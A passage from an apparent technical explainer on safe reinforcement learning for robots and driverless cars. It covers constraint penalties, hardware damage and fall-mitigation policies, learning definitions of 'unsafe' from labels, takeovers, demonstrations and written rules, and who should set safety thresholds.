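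The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can learn to recover. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward, perhaps because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Learning also failed when $p^{\max}$ was 1 for every constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore used 1 only for foot forces and forbidden contacts. For the other constraints, they raised $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

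The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If the robot loses a point at every step, as in the earlier staircase example, cutting future rewards reduces its losses, so training will favour breaking the limits. Adding a constant to the reward fixes this.

Constraints as Terminations reduces a robot's expected future reward by a fraction $\delta$ when it violates a constraint, whereas a fixed penalty subtracts the same number of points regardless of that reward. With a $\delta$ of 0.125, a robot with an expected 100 points still to come loses 12.5, while one that is stuck and has an expected 8 to come loses only 1. A robot that is doing badly therefore has little incentive to protect its motors. The advantage is that the designer avoids having to balance more than 60 separate weights against the reward.

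Methods that enforce a cost limit let the designer set how much violation to allow. Constraints as Terminations has no such setting, because $p^{\max}$ controls how heavily a violation is penalized, not how often violations may occur. The designer has to train the policy and then measure the violation rate. However, the method needs only a few extra lines of code, while methods that enforce a cost limit usually train additional networks.

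In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a method that penalizes costs above a limit, and earned about 15% more reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues implemented that method themselves and had to turn some of its constraints into rewards to make it learn, so another team might get better results with it. On the real robot, the policy cleared 79% of obstacles in 160 attempts and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

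That share doesn't measure how high the torque peaks were. At this rate, a robot that walks for an hour spends 18 seconds over the limit, which may be harmless if the torque is 3.1 N·m but may cause severe damage if it is 6 N·m.

### What broke on real robots

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) describe actual damage to robots that played one-against-one football. The robots were 51 centimetres tall and weighed 3.5 kg. All the training took place in simulation, so the damage occurred when the policies ran on the real robots.

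Fast gaits and hard kicks broke gears in the robots' knees, so Haarnoja and colleagues penalized torque peaks above 5 N·m at those joints. The peaks came from the foot hitting the ground or the ball. A limit on motor torque would never have detected them, because the motors in the simulator could produce at most 4.1 N·m. Haarnoja and colleagues write that with this penalty and a reward for staying upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears", but they don't report in the main text how many gears broke before or after.

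They also added bumpers to the torso, covered the pitch with rubber tiles and modified the hip joints to reduce fatigue breakages. They replaced the original forearms because their hook shape sometimes caught on the robot's cables, a design fault rather than a result of hard use. Any count of breakages therefore depends on the floor and padding as well as the policy.

Even so, the robots' performance declined quickly. Hip joints worked loose, joint sensors lost their calibration, and the robots needed regular maintenance. A penalty on knee torque measures neither problem. The training did prepare the policy for some drift, because each simulated episode had different joint-angle errors of up to 2.9 degrees.

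Operators can also prevent damage by putting less strain on the robot. Ségas and colleagues mention another team that had to slow down its four-legged robot in summer trials to keep the front-leg motors from overheating. If no motors burn out during a trial, the operators' caution may therefore be more responsible than the policy.

### When a fall is a failure

Many walking tasks end the episode with a low reward when the robot's body or knees touch the ground. That makes sense if the robot would break or couldn't get up. Otherwise it rules out useful practice in landing and standing up.

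Haarnoja and colleagues used both rules. While the robot was learning to score, a fall ended the episode. In the next stage, it lost points for each time step it spent on the ground but could get up and continue. On the real robots, the final policy got up in 0.93 seconds on average, compared with 2.52 seconds for a scripted routine. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that walks, runs, and gets up and carries on after a fall, and ran it on a 64.5 kg humanoid. A fall may only delay a robot that can get up, provided the landing does no damage.

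### SafeFall

Meng and colleagues divide the problem between two networks. A predictor monitors the robot while an ordinary policy controls its walking. When the predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable, a separate policy takes over and tries to land the robot with as little damage as possible.

The predictor was trained on 81,920 simulated runs. In the version with the best-documented balance between warning time and false alarms, the first two thirds of each fall were labeled safe, the last 0.2 seconds before impact were labeled falling, and the part in between was left out of training. These labels depend on what happened under the walking policy. They don't show that no action could have prevented the fall, so a state from which the predictor classifies a fall as "unavoidable" may not meet the definition of an unrecoverable state.

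The predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. It runs 50 times a second, so if its errors were independent, it would raise nearly two false alarms a minute, each of which could make a stable robot drop to the ground. But errors probably cluster in difficult moments, and the real robot had no false alarms in controlled push tests. The number of false alarms per hour of ordinary walking would be more informative.

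The landing policy's reward penalizes contact forces, forces inside the joints and torques above the rated maximum. It weights contact at 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Meng and colleagues based these weights on each part's replacement cost and its importance to the robot.

| Response to a simulated fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Hits a protected part |
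|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints yield against damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The main reductions, 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque, are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which requires no learning, they are 59% and 57%. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse (force multiplied by time) 22% lower than with damping. This supports the claim that the policy softens falls, but it doesn't confirm the larger reductions in force.

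Even with SafeFall, peak torque on the most heavily loaded joint averaged 2.47 times its rating. Meng and colleagues consider this acceptable because motors can often briefly withstand three to five times their rated torque. The peaks varied a lot between falls, so some probably exceeded three times the rating. The system is also reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, and falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage.

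### Other ways to score a landing

Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, trained a 16 kg two-legged robot to fall softly into a pose chosen by the user. The reward multiplies the force on each body part by a weight and penalizes the square of the result. The weights are 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows, and 1 for the legs and pelvis. The researchers based them on earlier damage, which had occurred mostly at the head, then at the shoulders and elbows. With these weights, a 250-newton blow to the head counts as much as a 1,000-newton blow to a leg. SafeFall's reward also protects the head, but it weights the head much more heavily relative to the legs, so about 1 newton on the head counts as much as 1,000 on a shin.

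A test with a simulated battery pack on the robot's back shows the effect of weighting. When the battery was weighted the same as everything else, it was hit with more than 3,322 newtons in the worst 5% of falls. With a weighting of 5, that figure dropped to 811 newtons, and nothing touched the battery in at least half the falls, but the robot ended up further from the chosen pose.

Strauch and colleagues also pushed a real robot over with a stick and had it land in ten different poses, with no noticeable damage. If it fell ten times, this result is compatible with a damage rate of up to 26% per fall, by the earlier calculation for zero observed events. Repeated falls also aren't independent, since a crack from one fall may open in a later one.

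The choice of damage proxy can change which landing looks best. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) measured contact force, the energy of moving parts, and how fast joints hit their end stops. The learned policy had the lowest force and energy, but joints hit their end stops more slowly when the robot held its initial pose. A walking policy that had not been trained on falls did worse than holding the pose on both force and end-stop impacts.

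Shi and colleagues first rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms, without measuring whether this protected it. The robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break the joints on a real robot. When the researchers penalized forces and joint overload instead, the robot bent its arms into a triangle that spread the impact.

Padding can reduce damage too. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a humanoid with soft protectors and a learned falling policy fell repeatedly without structural damage. Such results can't be credited to the policy alone without a comparison on the same robot. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so the robot can adapt its landing and recovery to the terrain, which may help on stairs, which SafeFall can't handle.

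### Carrying on with a broken motor or leg

Some policies are meant to keep working after a part fails. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Cully and colleagues, introduced a trial-and-error method that lets a damaged robot find a new way to move in less than two minutes. Earlier robots usually had to diagnose the fault and choose a prepared response, which works only for faults that the designer anticipated. With Cully and colleagues' method, the robot tries different behaviours until it finds one that works, without diagnosing the fault.

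*Hierarchical learning control for autonomous robots inspired by central nervous system* (2024) describes a six-legged robot that relearned how to cross a gap after one leg stopped responding, whether that leg was at the front, middle or back. Six legs make this much easier. A humanoid that loses a leg motor in mid-stride may hit the ground in under half a second, so it has no time for trial and error.

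A policy can adapt faster if it has practised with faults. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value $h$ and multiply the policy's action for that joint by it:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = h\, a_{\text{commanded}}.$$

A knee with health $h = 0.5$ carries out half of each command. A second network estimates each joint's health from recent commands and movements, so the policy can shift work to healthier joints. In simulated tests on walking robots and a robot arm, this method did better on the main measures than policies trained with weakened joints but no health estimate.

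The formula represents a weak motor well, but not the faults on the football robots, where a loose hip wobbled or a sensor reported the wrong angle. Shifting work to the healthy joints also puts more strain on them. If a motor supplies 1.5 times its usual torque to make up for a weak neighbour, its electrical heating rises to 2.25 times its usual level. A robot that tolerates one fault this way may soon cause another unless its designer also limits temperature.

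When a humanoid's motor fails, falling with little damage may be a better response than trying to stay up. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulated tests, a motor in the left leg or ankle stopped producing torque while the robot was walking. They judged the policy by how little damage the fall did, whereas a test of fault tolerance would have measured whether the robot stayed up. A policy that "handles a dead motor" could therefore be one that keeps the robot up or one that limits damage when it falls.

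### A humanoid that can spare itself by falling on someone

Suppose a humanoid robot trips in a corridor. If it falls backwards, its head will hit the floor and break, but if it twists forwards, it will land on a person and the robot will not be damaged.

SafeFall's policy can't make this choice deliberately, because it senses only the robot's own body and its reward has no term for people nearby. If a developer added cameras and put people into the simulator as soft objects, the reward might favour landing on them. In the spring model from the contact limits, peak force grows with the square root of stiffness. If a person's chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and the floor 1,000, an impact with the same energy produces about a sixth as much force against the chest as against the floor. A reward that penalizes only the force on the robot would therefore be higher for landing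 on the person.

Damage to the robot is better not counted as a safety matter, because adding repair costs to the same total as injuries lets the robot trade one for the other. Pricing both in dollars doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a falling robot can either break its head, which costs $20,000, or land on a person, and the designer values a statistical life at $11.6 million. If death is the only harm counted, the robot should land on the person whenever the chance of killing them is below about 1 in 580, which few people would accept. Walking also causes unavoidable wear, so a rule against all damage would forbid it.

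Damage to a robot can also endanger people later. A loose hip may give way on a staircase, and a robot with a broken camera may not see the next person in its path. Someone who treats every breakage as a cost to the owner will miss these risks. The car standards similarly address malfunctions when they create a hazard for people.

The designer can account for both human safety and repair costs by first limiting the risk to people, then minimising repair costs among the remaining actions. Damage to the robot counts towards the risk limit to the extent that it is likely to hurt someone. Under this rule, the humanoid falls backwards and breaks its head rather than endanger someone by falling the other way. The choice is harder if falling backwards would crush its battery and start a fire in a crowded corridor, because both falls would then endanger people. The designer has to compare those risks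 without counting the price of the robot.

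## Who decides what is unsafe

A designer who ranks the ways a humanoid robot can fall decides for everyone near it, without their input. Designers can also take a definition of "unsafe" from the law, from people who label images, from supervisors who take over, from expert demonstrations, or from models that read written rules. Each source misses some harms, and the people who define "unsafe" are often not the ones who get hurt.

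| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's judgement | Harms the engineer can foresee and measure | Harms nobody thought of | Anyone near the machine |
| Law and standards | Limits that bind every company alike | Machines and people outside their scope | The people they leave out |
| Human labels | Harms that people recognise on sight | Harms the images don't show | Whoever meets an unlabelled hazard |
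| A supervisor's takeovers | The moment a person lost confidence | The reason, and dangers noticed late | People nearby if the takeover is late, the owner if it is early |
| Demonstrations | Whatever the experts avoided | Why they avoided it | Often the owner of a needlessly cautious machine |
| Language models | Harms that depend on meaning, such as bleach in a drinking glass | Forces, speeds and distances | People whose situation the model misjudges |

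An engineer's threshold is useful because anyone can read it. Mestres and colleagues counted their humanoid as unsafe when its base dropped below 0.67 metres, and a critic can ask why they didn't choose 0.6. The answer may only be that 0.67 worked, since designers often choose such numbers by trial and error.

A standard can leave the decision to the engineer, as IEEE 2846 does by not setting values. ISO sets limits for contact with robots, but only for working adults, so a child hit by a robot arm built to those limits could be hurt if they are too high for children.

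### An instructor who drives off the road

In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a car to steer in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*. They had no access to the game's internal data, so they needed a definition of danger that worked on screen images. A human instructor deliberately alternated between driving safely and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. States where the car was on the road and facing the right way were labeled 1, and all others were labeled −1.

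A "safety network" learned to rate the safety of new states from these labels. During reinforcement learning, whenever the rating fell below a threshold, a policy that imitated a human driver took control until the car was out of danger. The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch of 15,000 frames (about 25 minutes of driving).

| Epochs of training | Random start | Start from imitation | Imitation and safety network |
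|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 116.6 | 67 | 47 |
| 3–12 | 104.7 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
| 12–39 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 36.1 |
| 39–120 | 41 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

The safety network roughly halved accidents in the last two stages. At the car's fixed speed of 50 km/h, 23.3 accidents per epoch is still about one per kilometre. By the end of training, however, the car could complete tracks without an accident.

The instructor didn't have to describe the edge of the road in words or coordinates. But the labels cover only what the instructor showed. There were no other vehicles, so "unsafe" never included hitting one. The speed was fixed, so the network couldn't learn that a bend that is safe at 50 km/h may be dangerous at 100. Collecting the unsafe examples was harmless in a game, but in a real vehicle someone would have to drive off the road.

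The number of labels also matters. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a separate network to reward driving in one lane. When trained on about 30,000 labelled images, the network classified 97% of new images correctly. With a fifth as many, it classified only 66% correctly, and the car trained with its rewards drove worse.

### What a takeover marks

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a real car, a small electric Renault Twizy, and let its safety driver define failure. The driver took over when the car left its lane and could no longer recover, and this ended the episode. The reward was forward speed, so the car learned to maximise the distance between takeovers.

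After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes, the best version drove a 250-metre private road without a takeover. A car that simply drove straight went 22.7 metres between takeovers. The earlier calculation for zero observed events shows that 250 metres without a takeover rules out only takeover rates above about one per 83 metres. Kendall and colleagues also report the best result for each version.

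Some takeovers had nothing to do with bad driving, such as when another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then choose "undo", which discarded the episode and restored the earlier policy. If the safety driver forgot to do this, the car would learn that it had made a mistake, and using "undo" too readily would erase real mistakes. Whether a takeover counted as a failure therefore depended on the safety driver's judgement afterwards.

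A takeover can reflect caution or danger, and a supervisor who always takes over at the same distance can produce both. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 25 metres from an obstacle on a good surface and 50 metres from it on a slippery one. A supervisor who always takes over at 45 metres is 20 metres early on the good surface and 5 metres too late on the slippery one.

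People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three handling tasks. They took over when the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed, but the quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not they intervened. Their corrections were often worse than the actions the trained robot eventually chose.

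These tasks rewarded success and did not measure injuries, so people might react differently to a car heading for a child. But a designer who treats every takeover as a sign of danger would teach this robot that hesitation is unsafe.

Whether a person intervenes also depends on their expectations and experience. *MILE* (2025) models a person as intervening when their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. If a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar, someone who expects it to stop may do nothing, while someone who doesn't will grab the controls. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure.

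The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have been slow. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that people supervising simulated cars sometimes reacted too late, or waited to see whether the car would recover. They asked the supervisors to grade each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a takeover too late to save the car).

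They then used a simulated highway to compare three ways of learning from takeovers, all based on imitating the supervisor. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| How the method uses takeovers | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Treats states more than 30 steps before a takeover as good | 100% |
| Copies only the supervisor's corrections | 85% |
| Learns a cost from the graded takeovers | 34% |

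The first method fails because it counts silence as approval. The third depends on supervisors grading honestly, and its failure rate rose to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' own grades with rough ones.

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by telling the supervisor when to intervene. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot hand with one operator, who could take over only when the hand was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A network learned to predict takeovers one step ahead, and training steered the policy away from states where a takeover was likely. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% under a method without a predictive model. The hand then opened the drawer by itself in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of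 20 under the other method. Each method had only one training run per task.

Under such a rule, the operator watches for danger as the researchers have defined it. Yin and colleagues kept the prediction out of the reward because it "predicts operator behavior, not task cost". *Res-HIL* (2026) does include takeovers in the reward, by penalizing the steps just before each one, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. It limits how many takeovers count in an episode, but within that limit a nervous operator still produces more penalties than a relaxed one for the same behaviour.

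### What safe drivers reveal

Experts can also show what is unsafe by avoiding it. A driver who crosses rough ground knows which slopes would flip the car but may be unable to write down a rule for identifying them. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. If a shortcut would have earned more reward and no expert took it, the method infers that a constraint rules it out.

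Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under certain assumptions the method recovers the backward reachable tube, not just the failure set. If the failure set is the places where trees stand, the tube also includes every state from which the expert's vehicle could no longer avoid a tree.

The proof begins with two instructions, "never hit a tree" and "never get into a position where you can't avoid one". A driver who obeys the first must also obey the second, because entering such a position leads to a crash. A driver who obeys the second also obeys the first, because the set of such positions (the tube) includes the crashes themselves (the failure set). Both instructions therefore produce the same driving, so nobody can tell from safe demonstrations, however many there are, which one the driver was following.

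The next step compares the expert with a learner that has no constraint. Let $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ be the share of time that the learner and the expert spend in state $s$. The classifier that best separates the two gives each state the score

$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The learner's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, so the learner visits every state at least sometimes. The expert never enters the tube, so $\rho_E$ is zero there and the score is infinite. Everywhere else both shares are positive, so the score is finite. For instance, a state where the learner spends 2% of its time and the expert 1% scores about 0.7.

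This requires the expert to visit every safe state at least sometimes, which real drivers don't do. If no one ever drives diagonally across an empty car park, the method may mark this as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many different tasks cover more of the safe states. The tube also assumes the worst possible disturbance. When disturbances are milder, an expert could pass through part of the tube unharmed, and the method would then mark that part as safe.

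They tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive round a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. The car moved forwards at 0.6 units of speed by default. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance could push it. A sluggish version could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at just 0.1 and had to turn away early. The two versions also had different turning-speed limits.

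Expert policies trained with knowledge of the obstacle supplied demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal. The constraint learned from the agile car nearly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was larger. Both resembled the true tubes, which Qadri and colleagues computed separately on a grid of eight million points. They attribute the errors to places the demonstrations didn't cover. The result explains why earlier studies, which often used agile systems, appeared to recover the failure set.

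The learned constraint therefore depends on the expert's vehicle. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a loaded lorry at 4 m/s², at 20 m/s the car's tube begins 25 metres from a wall and the lorry's 50 metres. A car trained with the lorry's constraint has to start braking at 50 metres, although 25 would be enough.

The opposite transfer works better. A lorry trained to stay out of the car's tube for the whole approach has to brake from 50 metres, which it should do anyway. Qadri and colleagues assume that the more agile vehicle's tube lies inside the less agile one's. A lorry that can avoid the wall forever can do so while staying outside its own tube, and therefore outside the car's smaller one, so the borrowed constraint doesn't restrict it any further. The assumption therefore doesn't support their expectation that such a transfer will make the less agile vehicle too cautious unless the first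 vehicle was agile enough for its tube to match the failure set.

However, using the car's constraint as a filter that acts only at the boundary is dangerous for the lorry. The filter would let the lorry continue at full speed until it was 25 metres from the wall, and the lorry would then hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the car and the lorry, that leaves the car's tube, which still extends 25 metres from the wall. Recovering the wall itself would require demonstrations from a vehicle that can stop almost instantly.

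### A spill has no outline

A robot can lift an open bag of sweets and spill them without colliding with anything. An engineer would need the position of every sweet and the shape of the soft bag to define this failure geometrically. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) define the failure with labelled images and then calculate when a spill can no longer be avoided.

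They start with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action would change it. They then train a classifier on the labels to give each latent state a margin, which is negative if the failure has happened. Finally, they calculate each state's value as in ordinary reachability analysis, but they use the model's predictions instead of known physics and average over those predictions instead of assuming the worst disturbance.

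Before the robot acts, a filter checks the value of the state the action would lead to. If that value is below a small threshold, the filter replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car whose true tube they could calculate. The filter worked from images and the car's heading, and its own avoidance policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 starting states where safety was possible. A version with access to the exact state kept it safe in 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

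In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the filter's value function classified failure as unavoidable at step 14, and the blocks were down at step 28. The table gives results from 50 attempts with each method.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Didn't finish |
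|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter on estimated risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter on estimated risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10. If the attempts were independent, two equally safe methods would differ this much in roughly one comparison in ten. The stricter risk limit stopped most attempts, but the arm was no safer than with the latent filter.

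In the real-world test, a robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and people labelled the failures. Nakamura and colleagues trained a bad policy on a bag they had secretly sealed, so it learned to lift from the closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

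The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. The encoder may have recognised these as bags of sweets, but the world model had not learned how they move.

The definition of failure depends on what people labelled. A classifier trained on spills is not trained to count a bag that tears without losing any sweets as a failure, unless someone adds pictures of torn bags. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the definition easier to change by letting the user specify a failure through its similarity to a latent state. A threshold sets how similar a state must be to count, so someone still has to choose how much damage makes a bag "torn".

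The world model can also be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar scenes and make the safety estimates too optimistic. Its compressed state may also leave out important information, such as the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot or cold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) therefore notes that a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically apply to the real system. Nakamura and colleagues also say their implementation has no formal guarantee.

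### Rules in words

Pouring bleach into a drinking glass is dangerous because someone may drink it, even if the robot hits nothing, spills nothing and stays below every force limit. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses a set of questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, to test whether models recognize such dangers. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and gives an instruction. The model judges whether the instruction is desirable, and its score measures how well its answers agree with people's.

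In some tests the model first reads a constitution, a written list of rules for robots. Isaac Asimov's first law, for instance, forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. This law covers the bleach example but doesn't specify how hard a robot arm may press on a hand. More specific rules give more guidance on the cases they mention but may miss others. The benchmark's designers study this trade-off and a method that amends the rules automatically.

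Agreement with people can be a misleading measure of safety. If people approve of 90% of the instructions in a test, a model that approves of everything agrees with them 90% of the time but rejects no dangerous instructions. Readers need to know how many dangerous instructions the model accepted and how many harmless ones it refused. The human answers can also be wrong. If the people who answer don't know that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, the test counts a model's refusal to mix them as an error.

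Even a perfect score would not show that a robot carries out approved instructions safely. A model may correctly approve the instruction "hand the child a cup" while the policy that carries it out swings the arm at the child's face. Written rules can specify which tasks a robot should refuse, but the robot also needs limits on force and speed for the tasks it accepts.

### Who should set the threshold

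In all six sources, someone has to choose a number. On a street where parked vans may hide a child, a car that drives 100 metres at 14 m/s instead of 10 saves its passenger about three seconds but hits much harder if a child steps out. The passenger and the company benefit, while the child bears most of the risk.

Developers have a good claim to decide what is unsafe because they know the machine and have the data. A serious crash can also ruin them, which gives them a reason to be careful. Tesla argues that a system that learns from human driving is incompatible with rules-based regulation. But a developer whose cars slow down beside every van may lose customers to one whose cars don't, and neither has to compensate people who worry when they cross the street.

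A regulator can remove that disadvantage by setting the same limit for everyone, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted for their safe-distance formula. But regulators depend on companies for much of their evidence, and a limit written into a rule may outlast the technology it was written for.

The people exposed to the risk know best what they are unwilling to accept, and most of them never agreed to share the road with a learning machine. But they disagree, and no car can satisfy those who demand no risk at all. Keeping driverless cars off the road also carries risk, because people remain exposed to crashes caused by human drivers.

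Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark.

This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. British courts use almost the same words to decide whether a person drove carelessly, but they judge one piece of driving after the event. A regulator has to judge millions of miles, and no one keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers.

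Parliament chose the wording of the standard, but whoever estimates the missing crash rate for careful drivers sets the threshold. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with 1 per million miles would pass easily if careful drivers have half as many crashes as the benchmark, but would fail if they have a fifth as many, because the limit would then be about 0.75.

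A human standard can also be too lenient for a machine in some situations. Suppose a car pulls in 12 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower than the vehicle behind, which can brake at 8 m/s². A careful person who needs 1.2 seconds to react hits the car before slowing down at all. A computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only about 8 metres to match the car's speed, so it can avoid the crash. A rule that requires only what a careful person could have done would excuse the computer for a collision it could have prevented.

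The strongest reason to give exposed people a say is that total injuries can fall while injuries to one group rise. If human drivers injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, and a driverless fleet on the same roads injures 40 and 22, total injuries fall from 100 to 62. The fleet could pass a test based on the total even though it injures more pedestrians. A separate limit for pedestrians would prevent this. Companies have little reason to propose one, so pedestrians will probably have to press the regulator to set it.
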